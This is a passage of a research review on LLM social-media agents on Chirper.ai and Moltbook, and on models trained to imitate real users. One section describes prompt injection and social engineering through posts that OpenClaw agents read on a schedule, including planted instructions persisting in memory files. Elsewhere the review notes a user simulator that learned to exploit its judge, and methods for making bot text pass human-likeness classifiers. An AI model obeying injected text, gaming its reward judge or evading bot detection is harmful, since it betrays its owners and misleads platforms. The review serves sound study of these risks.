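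Hashemi and Macy attribute this to social influence. Agents connected by a follow grew more alike the longer the connection lasted, and their similarity rose about sixfold in a year. The same happened among 4,805 agents who had never had a backstory, so similar backstories alone can't explain it. But the change of base model could produce some of the same pattern, since accounts that move to the same new model will tend to take on its traits together. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive, not causal.

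Fadaei and colleagues handle this problem better, though only for one trait. They had GPT-4o mini rate how masculine or feminine each agent's language was each week, on a scale from 0 to 100. They tested whether an agent's score moved towards the average of the accounts it followed, after subtracting the agent's usual level and any change that affected all agents in the same week. That subtraction should remove most of the effect of a platform-wide switch of models. They found no clear influence in the early months, and a modest but statistically significant one between weeks 33 and 48. Individual agents' scores also swung back and forth from week to week, even though creators usually specified a gender.

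The backstory still predicts a good deal. Hashemi and Macy trained a model to guess from it whether an agent's posts about humans were favourable or hostile, and got an F1 score of 80. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's guesses that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 100 is perfect.) Adding the posts and opinions of neighbouring accounts brought small but real gains, raising this score to 83 and the score for political leaning from 64 to 69.

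Some popular subjects on the platform came from neither the backstories nor ordinary human conversation. Hashemi and Macy found long-running discussions about AI rights and whether the world is a simulation, as well as the hashtag #KillAllHumans and its counterpart, #SaveHumanity.

### A mutiny the bots missed

On 24 June 2023, the Wagner mercenary group marched on Moscow. Posts on Twitter with the hashtag #Russia rose from about half a million a day to nearly 3.5 million. On Chirper, according to Li and colleagues, the daily number stayed at around 110.

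The agents could have found out about the mutiny, since they had a search tool and instructions to look for current trends, and they often reposted material from Reddit and YouTube. But the model generated its search queries in character, and an agent playing a retired sailor who likes jazz will probably search for jazz. GPT-3.5's training data also ended in 2021, so it gave the model no reason to search for news of a mutiny. People hear about big news even without looking for it because everyone around them is talking about it, but no one on Chirper was talking about the mutiny.

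This finding rests on a single event and a small daily count. The later Chirper studies didn't repeat the test, so it is unknown whether the finding held after the change of models. An operator could fix much of the problem by putting the day's headlines in every prompt.

### Toxic posts

Li and colleagues rated the texts with Perspective, a Google tool that scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, more than 97% of the content and more than 99% of the accounts were harmless. Of the toxic behaviour, 38.5% was sexual harassment, 21.4% threats, 13.7% trolling and 6.3% hatred of particular groups. A few accounts did almost all of the trolling. The hateful posts puzzled the researchers, because ChatGPT refused when they asked it directly to write posts as a racist.

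Part of the toxicity comes from the agents' creators. Coppolillo and colleagues used a Google model to check the descriptions of agents that had written toxic comments under both toxic and harmless posts. About 32% of the descriptions explicitly called for toxic content, most often sexual.

Later studies traced toxic content to more than a tiny minority of accounts. Using the same tool and cut-off as earlier work, Hashemi and Macy found that 31% of agents had published at least one toxic post, and that most toxic posts came from agents that wrote a moderate number of them. Zhu and colleagues found that accounts with harmless descriptions wrote 44% of the harassing content. Some of the difference is a matter of time, since the agents in the 2026 study averaged more than 200 posts each, and the more an account posts, the more likely it is to post something toxic. The change of models may also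 have contributed. The developer of one new model, a version of Dolphin, had deliberately filtered refusals out of its training data.

Toxic posts seem to attract toxic replies. In Zhu and colleagues' data, an average of 16.7% of the comments under an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% under other posts. Most abusive comments still appeared under harmless posts, because there were many more harmless posts.

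Coppolillo and colleagues go further and argue that exposure makes agents toxic. They could predict with 87% accuracy whether an agent would ever write a toxic comment, using only the number of toxic posts it had commented on. This evidence is weaker than the 87% figure suggests, because 61% of the agents wrote at least one toxic comment, so guessing "yes" every time would be right 61% of the time. An agent that comments a lot will also run into more toxic posts and have more chances to write something toxic, even if neither causes the other. The probability of a toxic comment also rose with the number of harmless posts an agent had answered, although less steeply.

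Changing the prompt may reduce toxic posting. Hashemi and Macy asked 500 agents with a record of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. Agents whose prompt included a step for considering the possible harm were 43% less willing. The researchers measured only the agents' answers and did not check what they later posted.

### Can detectors find them?

Li and colleagues tested two existing detectors that classify an account by its profile and individual posts. When Chirper accounts replaced older bots, one detector's F1 score fell from 0.757 to 0.708 and the other's from 0.855 to 0.827. The drops were fairly small, but the human accounts came from Twitter and the bots from Chirper, so differences between the two sites may have helped the detectors.

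Detecting bots from their text alone is harder. Zhu and colleagues tested seven methods that need no training examples and rely on statistics such as how predictable each word is. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bot post a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the best method scored 0.667. Three of the seven scored below 0.5, which means the difference they rely on was reversed on Chirper. Using longer posts didn't help much. The tests measured predictability with GPT-2, a model from 2019, so they don't show that the text was undetectable in principle.

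Hashemi and Macy used Sapling's commercial detector and found that Chirper posts became easier to recognise as AI-generated over the year. They suggest that the agents were reinforcing one another's style. The platform's new models may instead have been easier for Sapling to recognise. Newer detectors, including those tested on the simulated Reddit botnet BotSim, also use the connections between accounts.

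### Who follows whom

Chirper's network differed from Mastodon's in ways that a detector might use. Zhu and colleagues found that 76% of Chirper's accounts belonged to a single group in which any account could reach any other through a chain of follows. On Mastodon, the largest such group held 26%. But two contacts of the same account were less often connected to each other on Chirper. The clustering coefficient, which measures this, was 0.095 on Chirper and 0.149 on Mastodon.

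When the researchers removed the 5% most central accounts, clustering almost vanished on Mastodon but fell only to 0.060 on Chirper. The feed may partly explain this, because one of its five sources was random posts, which regularly showed every agent strangers it could follow. Agents also had no schoolfriends or colleagues to connect with on the platform.

In Hashemi and Macy's data, 43% of follows were mutual, similar to the rate on human platforms. But an unusually large number of accounts had between 10 and 25 connections. Earlier researchers had found a similar excess on platforms with both people and bots, and attributed it to the bots.

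The agents also tended to connect with others like themselves (homophily). He et al. found that communities formed within the first month around shared languages and, among English-speaking accounts, around similar content. Hashemi and Macy found the same tendency over the full year. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow accounts that were already similar to them, so the similarity can't all come from agents influencing each other after they connected.

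Both papers treat this as unprompted human-like behaviour, but the tools probably encouraged it. An agent that plays a cat lover searches for posts about cats, and the program returns a list of posts whose authors the agent can follow. Accounts find one another differently on Moltbook, where agents check a forum on a timer.

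## Moltbook: agents that check a forum on a timer

Moltbook is a forum much like Reddit that opened to AI agents in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities called submolts, and people can read but are not supposed to post. The agents run on their owners' computers and have other jobs besides posting, whereas Chirper.ai ran its accounts on its own servers.

Most Moltbook agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger that turns a language model into a personal assistant. It can manage files on the owner's device and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026).

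### Text files and a heartbeat

OpenClaw stores an agent's settings in a folder of plain-English text files, which it loads at the start of a session. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, MEMORY.md holds earlier notes, and HEARTBEAT.md lists recurring tasks.

Changing SOUL.md alone can greatly alter an agent's behaviour. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* studied five Moltbook agents that shared a base model and differed only in this file. Oracle, whose SOUL.md specified rare but confident statements, averaged 9 words per post or comment. Explainer averaged 261, and an agent with the default file averaged 92.

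In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) describes how an agent joins. The owner sends it a link to SKILL.md, an instruction file on Moltbook's website. The agent downloads the file, registers through the site's API and gives the owner a link to claim the account. The owner confirms the claim by posting on X. Following SKILL.md, the agent also adds a task to its own HEARTBEAT.md. The task is to download another file from Moltbook and follow it if at least four hours have passed since the last visit.

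OpenClaw's scheduler, the heartbeat, wakes the agent at regular intervals to work through its task list. When a visit to Moltbook is due, the agent reads the feed, decides whether to post or comment, and goes idle until the next heartbeat. Most agent turns therefore start on a schedule, though a mention of the agent's name can also trigger one.

Because agents download the instructions again at each visit, Moltbook can change what thousands of them do by editing one page. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared archived copies of the instruction files with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. On 5 February, the site shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. On 8 February, it limited what new agents could do, and their average number of actions on the first day fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March,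 it added a rule against posting just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%.

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents carry out the steps on their checklist and ignore general advice. For instance, the site had long encouraged upvoting, yet 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. The argument is plausible, but this example supports it only weakly. After upvoting became a checklist step in March, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, though the data cover just four days.

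On 10 March 2026, Meta agreed to buy Moltbook and bring its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). The forum kept growing afterwards. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analyses over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions in the first 40 days had stopped acting more than two days before that period ended.

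### Testing which agents ran unprompted

Within days of the launch, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, debated their own consciousness and written manifestos against humanity. Owners can tell their agents to post something at any moment, and these posts look the same on the forum as unprompted ones. Screenshots still spread widely as evidence of what AI agents do when left alone.

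Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell the two apart by their timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner's requests come whenever the owner feels like it. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Suppose an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average is 4. The squared differences from the average are 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, so the standard deviation is √0.5 = 0.71 and the CoV is 0.71/4 = 0.18. A second agent with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average. Its squared differences are 9, 9, 9 and 81, with a mean of 27, so the standard deviation is 5.20 and the CoV is 1.30.

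Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-prompted. Five days after the first version, Li published a revision with more data and a higher minimum number of posts. The results changed considerably:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 5 February | 10 February |
| Minimum posts per account | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
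| Autonomous (CoV below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear (0.5 to 1) | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-prompted (above 1) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Part of the drop in autonomous accounts could come from the new minimum number of posts. An account with three posts has only two gaps between them, and two random gaps are often similar in length. With the formula above, an account that posts at completely random times has a 50% chance of scoring below 0.5 after three posts and about a 20% chance after five, so some of the accounts classified as autonomous probably scored that low by chance.

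Errors in the other direction are likely too, because an agent can decide not to post. If it checks the forum every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its CoV over a long period approaches √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its checks would score about 0.71, which counts as unclear, even if its owner never intervenes. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to score below 0.5.

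Skipped checks alone can't push the long-run score above 1, but other causes of irregular timing can. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts Li's point that regular timing is a sign of automation, but argues that irregular timing doesn't prove a person was involved. The other causes it lists include mentions that wake an agent early, retries after the site limits an agent's requests, laptops that shut down, and owners who run out of tokens. The site's own change of schedule is another possible cause. An agent with four gaps of four hours, followed by forty gaps of 30 minutes, scores 1.23 even though it kept perfectly to both schedules. This matters most for the revised version, which includes five days after the change.

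Zerhoudi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that irregular accounts can be fully automated. They examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of their study, counting both posts and comments, and 99 had a CoV above 0.7. One had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for an owner to have prompted each one by hand. These accounts probably ran on scripts that acted in bursts, a pattern that fits neither of Li's two categories.

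### The shutdown

Li's main check on the method came from an unplanned outage. Moltbook went offline after researchers at the security firm Wiz found that its database was open to anyone. When the site came back on 3 February, it had reset every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected the agents with attentive owners to return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

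The paper gives two dates for the start of the shutdown, 31 January and 1 February. According to its methods section, the site was offline from about 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February. That is nearly 68 hours, but Li reports 44. Starting one day later gives 43 hours and 50 minutes, so 1 February is probably correct. However, Li's data include 101 comments from 2 February, when the site should have been offline all day, so the shutdown may not have been complete. The 87.7% figure depends only on when the site came back, but Li's comparisons of posts before and after the shutdown use the earlier start date, so they may leave out a day of normal activity.

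More seriously, the shutdown itself makes an account look irregular. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, goes offline with the site and returns as soon as it can might have gaps of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 44 hours. Their average is 12 hours and their standard deviation is 16, so the CoV is 1.33. Any early returner that had posted before the shutdown has a gap like this, while an account that never came back does not. Li describes no step that removes the shutdown from the calculation. If the gap was left in, early returners would mostly look irregular whether or not anyone was prompting them.

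The revised version reports that 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February, up from 9.2% just before the restart. Li attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents resuming without manual reconfiguration, before human operators returned. That contradicts the argument that irregular accounts came back first because every agent needed its owner to reconnect it. The revised version also reports no significant link between an account's timing and either promotional content or the type of X account that owned it, although the first version had reported weak links with both.

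Li also traced six viral themes to the first account that posted about each, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. In the first version, three were irregular, one was in between and two had posted too little to classify. Even a random sample of four classified accounts would have a 29% chance of including no autonomous ones. One theme, the phrase "my human", appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown. It has a simpler explanation, since SKILL.md suggested sharing something the agent had helped its human with.

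Li is probably right that people were behind much of the early drama, but the timing test can't measure how much. An agent that posts on a regular schedule may still be following its owner's instructions, since an owner can write a religion into SOUL.md and the agent can then post about it whenever the heartbeat runs.

### How many people were behind the agents?

According to Li, Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, an average of 88 agents per person. The site did not limit registrations, so a short program could create thousands of accounts. Li also cites a 404 Media investigation which found that anyone could post as any agent through the exposed database. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Moltbook has since fixed the flaws Wiz described.

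Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled more than one agent, and concluded that the platform had no bot farms. This seems to conflict with Wiz's findings because they counted only agents with a linked owner, while Wiz counted every agent in the database, including unclaimed ones. One person can also run several agents through separate X accounts. The median linked X account had no followers, and 71.1% had neither a picture nor a bio.

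Account names and comment timing also suggest bulk operation. Li found that 31% of the accounts in the first version shared a base name with at least two others, including 167 called coalition_node plus a suffix. Some of these matches are surely coincidences, since 125 accounts had names based on "Gpt". The comments are stronger evidence. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li had collected by 5 February, and they wrote nearly all of these on that day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

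### Comments without conversations

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 active agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Nearly every post got a comment, typically within half a minute, but 93.5% of comments got no reply. The deepest thread had five levels.

Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of all messages, and seven texts accounted for 16.1%. Several of the most common texts advertised cryptocurrencies. The remaining messages shared few words. This suggests that many duplicates came from scripts that sent a fixed text, because a language model that writes a new comment each time rarely produces the same long message twice. The duplication rate is therefore a poor measure of how repetitive LLM-written posts are.

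The lack of conversation continued after the first few days. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40-day data, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. They trace this to the checklist, which had no step for reading replies until March. Roytburg and Ippolito's simulator, which takes its personas from Moltbook, includes replies to an agent's posts in that agent's next prompt. But reading replies may not be enough to start a conversation, since the share of threads in which the author took part hardly changed in the four days of data after Moltbook added the step.

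Pairs of agents also rarely commented on each other's posts. Holtz found that when one agent had replied to another, the second had replied to the first about 20% of the time. Over the 40 days, the figure was 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

Moltbook looks more human in aggregate. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that activity and popularity were distributed among agents much as they are among people, with a few accounts and posts attracting most of the attention. Interest in posts also faded over time in a similar way. Holtz points out that such patterns arise in many kinds of networks, including ones without social interaction. They are therefore weak evidence that bots behave like people, and a simulation that reproduces them may still generate unrealistic conversations.

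### Do agents stick to their bios?

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the vocabulary of Moltbook agents' bios and posts overlapped by only 2.3%. They measured this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. On Chirper, by contrast, more than half of new accounts' posts repeated a keyword from the profile.

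This measure gives low scores whenever one text is much shorter than the other. If a bio has 12 different words and the agent's posts have 300, the overlap can't exceed 12/300 = 4%, even if the agent uses every word of its bio. Most bios on Moltbook are short taglines, so we can't conclude much from the 2.3% overlap alone.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their bio. The instruction files may help explain this, because every example in them used the community called "general", which received 63.4% of all posts.

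Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, offer better evidence of a mismatch between agents' bios and what they post. They used embeddings to compare the meaning of each agent's bio with that of its posts and comments, then shuffled these among agents to get random pairs. They set a similarity threshold that only 5% of the random pairs exceeded. When paired with their own author's bio, 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments exceeded it. By this measure, an agent's posts matched its own bio hardly better than they matched another agent's.

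One reason is that over half of the posts in the MoltNet data were short pieces of code for creating or trading mbc-20, a cryptocurrency token on the platform. Such code won't resemble a bio about philosophy or cooking. On 9 February alone, 356,389 of these posts appeared.

An agent's bio may also differ completely from its persona, which is written in SOUL.md, a file on the owner's computer that these researchers couldn't read. The agents Oracle and Explainer followed their SOUL.md files closely. A weak match with the bio therefore doesn't rule out a strong influence from the persona.

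### Rewards and local norms

Feng and colleagues followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that, like people, agents respond to rewards and enforce the customs of their communities. They disagree with the view that agents' social behavior is only superficial.

One test of the effect of rewards measured what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was around 60% among the agents with the most karma (the site's running score of approval) and about 35% among agents with middling karma, so the typical agent posted less after its greatest success than before it. For the popular agents, continued posting could also be the cause of high karma, because an agent that keeps posting for weeks has more time to collect it.

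Among 9,214 agents with a long enough bio and posting history, 71% wrote posts that were less like their bio after their most popular post than before it. Feng and colleagues interpret this as agents drifting away from their personas in response to approval. The flood of token posts may explain some of the drift, since an agent that started making them after its most popular post would show the same change. An upvote can affect an agent's behaviour only if the score, or a note about it, appears in a later prompt.

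The evidence for norms is somewhat stronger. In 130 of the 189 larger communities, Feng and colleagues found at least one group of posts that followed a clear convention, as judged by a language model. The flood of token posts was also a natural test of whether agents object when others ignore local customs. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, the researchers found 886 different posts discussing the flood, and 305 of them were complaints. One agent complained that its feed was "90% JSON blobs". Complaints also appeared in half of the communities that discussed the flood but had received no token posts themselves.

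These complaints respond to a specific, recent event on the forum, which a fixed template could not do. But there were only 305 complaints, compared with roughly 600,000 token posts, and some may have come from annoyed owners. Language models are also trained on many complaints about spam, so the agents may have picked up the habit in training rather than on Moltbook.

### Why reading the feed is risky

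Any bot that reads other people's posts is open to prompt injection, because the model can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text in its prompt. A heartbeat agent is especially exposed because it reads strangers' posts several times a day, often with nobody watching. On Chirper, an injected instruction could at worst make an account post something odd, but an OpenClaw agent may have access to its owner's files, messages and passwords, and can run commands on the computer. If the agent copies a malicious instruction into MEMORY.md, that instruction can reappear in later sessions.

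Estimates of how common the attacks are depend heavily on what researchers count. The Simula Research Laboratory, cited by Li, found prompt injections in 2.6% of content. If those were spread evenly, an agent that read 20 posts per visit would have a 41% chance of encountering at least one on each visit (1 − 0.974²⁰). If it visited every 30 minutes, it would almost certainly encounter several a day.

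10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 228,684 posts and found 18.28% harmful, but most of those involved hostility or manipulation rather than technical attacks. Only 1.48% were explicitly malicious, a category that includes scams, attempts to steal login details and instructions to run dangerous commands. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) found adversarial content, also broadly defined, in 12.8% of 370,737 posts.

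Many attacks look more like ordinary persuasion than hidden code. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that 31.9% of attacks used social engineering, which means manipulating the target into cooperating, and only 3.7% used prompt injection. A filter that looks only for suspicious commands would miss many attacks. Adversarial posts also got six times as much engagement as normal ones. These figures count attempts, and the number of agents that obeyed could be far lower.

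Agents regularly download instructions from Moltbook and follow them, so an attacker who took control of the site could send new instructions to all of them at once without posting. Willison warned about this in the forum's first week, before Wiz's discovery of the open database became public.

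## Imitating real accounts from their history

The accounts on Chirper.ai and Moltbook play invented characters, so their posts can't be compared with a real person's. Other researchers try to copy real accounts, which lets them compare the model's choices with what the person did. In *PsyMemBehav* (2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe a system that uses a person's history and a discussion thread to predict which post or comment the person responded to, whether they commented, liked or reposted, and the text of any comment.

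The system counts replies as comments and quote posts as reposts. The data include the posts people reacted to but not the ones they scrolled past, so ignoring a post isn't one of the options, and the system predicts only which reaction someone had.

### From a history to a prediction

The data cover 5.57 million actions by 5,862 people on Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, or about 950 per person. Very active accounts are probably overrepresented, since the researchers needed people with long histories. They used 5,000 people for training and kept the other 862 for validation and testing.

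For each prediction, the model receives a profile, five memories, the current thread and a list of posts and comments that the person could have responded to. A language model creates the profile by reading the older part of the person's history and estimating their scores on 41 traits. Twenty-two are general traits, such as extraversion, respect for tradition and concern for fairness. The other 19 describe online behaviour, such as anger, trolling, and how readily the person replies, likes or reposts.

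The program selects the memories with BM25, a formula from search engines. It compares the words in the current thread with those in each past post, and rare words count for more. For a past post of average length, each shared word adds

rarity × f(k + 1)/(f + k)

where f is the number of times the word appears in the past post, and k is a constant, often 1.2. One mention adds 1 × rarity, while ten mentions add only 1.96 × rarity, so a post can't win just by repeating a word. Unlike the memory in *Generative Agents*, this one ignores recency and importance. If the thread is about a train strike, a two-year-old post about train strikes beats yesterday's post about football. The weakness is that BM25 only matches words, so it could miss an old post about "rail walkouts".

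The model first identifies which traits and memories are relevant to the thread. It then selects a target and an action, and generates the text if the action is a comment.

PsyMemBehav's training has two stages. First, because the data contain people's actions but not their reasons, a second model writes a plausible explanation for each action, and a judge model discards explanations that don't fit the person's profile, their memories or the thread. PsyMemBehav then learns to produce both the explanation and the action. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the explanations are what people were thinking.

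In the second stage, the researchers pair the system's answer to a training example with one built from the person's real behaviour. A judge model scores both on ten criteria, and the system learns to prefer the higher-scoring one. Choosing the right action counts double but still makes up only 2/11 of the score.

### What the scores mean

The table compares the larger version of PsyMemBehav with the model it started from, Qwen3.5-27B, and with several general models. All received the same information about each person.

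| | Correct action | Correct target | Text quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsyMemBehav 27B | 71.4% | 65.3% | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 59.5% | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.3% | 47.0% | 46.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 57.2% | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 58.8% | 54.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.6% | 47.9% | 44.3 |

Training clearly helped, since a 27-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger ones. But the general models had no training on this task, and newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.2 might do better. The 71.4% is hard to interpret without knowing how common each action was. If 60% of the recorded actions were comments, a program that always answered "comment" would score 60%.

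The text score is the average of seven ratings by Gemini 3 Flash, which cover meaning, intent, emotion, stance, style, use of memory and naturalness. When people rated 150 of the outputs, their average was 54.4, against Gemini's 55.5. The similar averages are reassuring for comparisons between systems, but they don't show whether Gemini and the human raters agreed about individual comments. Four other judge models also ranked PsyMemBehav first.

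The researchers then removed parts of a smaller, 9-billion-parameter version that had completed only the first training stage:

| | Correct action | Correct target | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 53.6% | 46.6% | 43.4 |
| Without general traits | 52.5% | 43.8% | 39.7 |
| Without online-behaviour traits | 52.4% | 42.3% | 41.1 |
| Without the step that selects relevant evidence | 51.3% | 41.0% | 38.8 |
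| Without the step that reasons about the action | 50.5% | 40.6% | 39.4 |

Removing either group of traits lowered action accuracy by only about one point, perhaps because the remaining traits and the memories supply much of the same information. It did more harm to the choice of target and to the text. Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of past posts given to the model, and text quality peaked at five. Fewer posts left out relevant history, while more added repetition and noise. The test doesn't show how much worse the system would be with no memories.

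The training method affected the model's action accuracy more than either group of traits did. Training the 9B model on people's behaviour without explanations lowered its accuracy from 51.6% to 49.2%. Adding the explanations raised it to 53.6%, and the second stage raised it to 59.5%.

### Three tests of realism

A simulated user can be realistic in at least three ways. It can take the same action as the person it imitates, write text that passes for theirs, or reproduce the patterns of a real crowd when combined with many other simulated users.

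A model that is better at predicting what individual users do can be worse at reproducing the behavior of the group. Suppose 100 people each have a 60% chance of commenting on a post and a 40% chance of liking it. A model that always predicts a comment is right 60% of the time, but it produces 100 comments where the real thread has about 60. A model that chooses at random with 60–40 odds produces the right number of comments on average, but it is right about individual people only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

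Zhang and colleagues also tested groups by letting simulated users continue real threads. They measured how often pairs of users replied to each other, the mix of opinions, and how much attention went to the most prominent users. PsyMemBehav had the lowest average error, at 0.081, followed by GPT-5.4 at 0.099. GPT-5 had almost the same text score as GPT-5.4, but its group error was 0.233. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right action more often than GPT-5 but had the highest group error, at 0.319.

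All the models produced too many mutual replies. In the real threads, 4.3% of the pairs who interacted had replied to each other, compared with 12.1% for PsyMemBehav, 18.2% for GPT-5.4 and 45.8% for Qwen3.7-Max. Moltbook's agents have the opposite problem, as they rarely answer one another. The difference may be because the simulated users in these threads could not stay silent.

### Choosing the action

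In *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?*, Qiu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested models on both predicting users' actions and writing their tweets, using 3,990 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from autumn 2020. For each tweet, a model predicted whether a user would retweet a popular tweet, quote it, or write a new tweet on the same subject. If it predicted a quote or a new tweet, it also wrote the text. Each action made up a third of the data, so random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

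| Correct action | Popular tweet only | With user profile | With profile and past reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 42.2% | 28.8% |
| o1-mini | 33.2% | 52.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.4% | 53.2% | 33.7% |

Without information about the user, the models did no better than chance and predicted far too many quotes. Adding the user's profile helped a lot. Adding examples of the user's past reactions then made the predictions worse but the text better. DeepSeek-R1's action accuracy fell by almost 20 points, while the share of its texts with the right stance rose from 63% to 70%.

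Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralize from a few examples. If someone's only recorded reaction is a retweet, the model may predict another. The scores of o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 support this, since both were below 30% with one example and improved steadily with more. The best predictor was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which scored 57.1% after training on labelled examples.

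One of the three categories, people who wrote a new tweet in response to a popular one, is questionable. The researchers identified these people by looking for similar tweets from the following week. Some of them may never have seen the popular tweet, in which case there was no reaction to predict.

The results from PsyMemBehav suggest that newer models are better at this, but the two tests offer different choices, so 71% and 57% aren't comparable. Neither test shows whether a model can predict when the person would ignore a post. Suppose a person reads 100 posts and reacts to two. A model that wrongly reacts to one in ten of the other 98 will add about ten reactions, making the account far too active even if the model always chooses correctly between a like and a repost.

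### Writing text that passes for the person's

Researchers usually test whether text sounds human by asking people, but people miss many differences that software can measure. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues therefore used a classifier instead of human judges. They had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies in the style of particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. They mixed these with an equal number of human messages, trained BERT to tell the two apart, and tested it on messages it hadn't seen. If the imitations were perfect, BERT would be right only 50% of the time.

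With a persona description in the prompt, the models never got the classifier's accuracy below 85%. The researchers then made a series of adjustments:

- **A persona description** made little difference compared with a prompt that said nothing about the user, and sometimes made the text easier to detect.
- **Ten of the user's past replies** lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points.
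- **Past posts on related subjects** lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
- **Fine-tuning**, which means further training on the users' own messages, had mixed results. It helped most with models that already had training as assistants, and backfired with some of the others.

The best combinations lowered the classifier's accuracy to between 75% and 85% for the most human-sounding models. Having each model write 20 replies and keeping the one that a second classifier rated most human usually lowered it by another 5 to 10 points, but no model brought it down to 50%.

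This suggests that a few real posts help a model imitate someone more than a paragraph about their personality does. Ten replies show specific habits, such as whether the person uses capital letters, that are missing from a description like "sarcastic and concise", which fits millions of people.

The adjustments also changed which features helped identify the models' text. On X, hashtags and emojis had been among the strongest clues but became much less important. Average word length became the best clue on all three platforms. Toxicity remained useful, and differences in emotional language persisted, mainly in positive emotion on X and Bluesky and negative emotion on Reddit. The instruction to write one sentence may also have helped the classifier, since people sometimes write more than one.

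Pagan and colleagues also measured how similar each reply was in meaning to what the person had actually written. The prompts that made text harder to detect lowered this similarity, for example from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. The researchers conclude that sounding human and saying what the person would say are competing goals.

Their own selection experiment fits a weaker conclusion. They picked the most human-sounding of the 20 replies, and separately the one closest in meaning to the real reply. The two picks matched 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. If sounding human and matching the real reply's meaning were competing goals, the picks should have matched less often than chance. The two goals seem nearly unrelated, so improving one probably does little for the other.

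### Results with newer models

The models in that study are now old, and all had 4 to 8 billion parameters except one with 70 billion. The largest was no harder to detect than the small ones. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), however, compared two open-weight models and found the larger one's text harder to classify.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model's size alone isn't enough for it to imitate people well. The researchers gave models a person's history and a conversation to reply to, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to tell the model's reply from the person's. GPT-5 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did little better than Qwen3-8B. Their replies were long, cautious and recognisably an assistant's. On Reddit, GPT-5's replies still matched the content of the real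 ones well, probably because a long answer covers more of the points the person might make.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to pass this test. During training, another judge model scored each pair of replies from 1 (the human reply is clearly the real one) to 7 (the model's reply looks like the real one). The reward was

reward = (min(score, 5) − 1)/6

Because of the cap at 5, the model gains nothing by looking much more human than the real user. Without the cap, the model had learned to exploit the judge's preferences.

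Claude rated the trained model above all the others, and human judges who saw the person's history chose its Reddit replies over the real ones about half the time. Its replies were also as close in meaning to the real ones as those of a model trained specifically for similarity. This is further evidence that a model doesn't have to trade seeming human against matching the meaning of real replies. However, a judge comparing two replies is easier to fool than a classifier trained on thousands of the model's texts, and Wang and colleagues didn't report testing the model against such a classifier.

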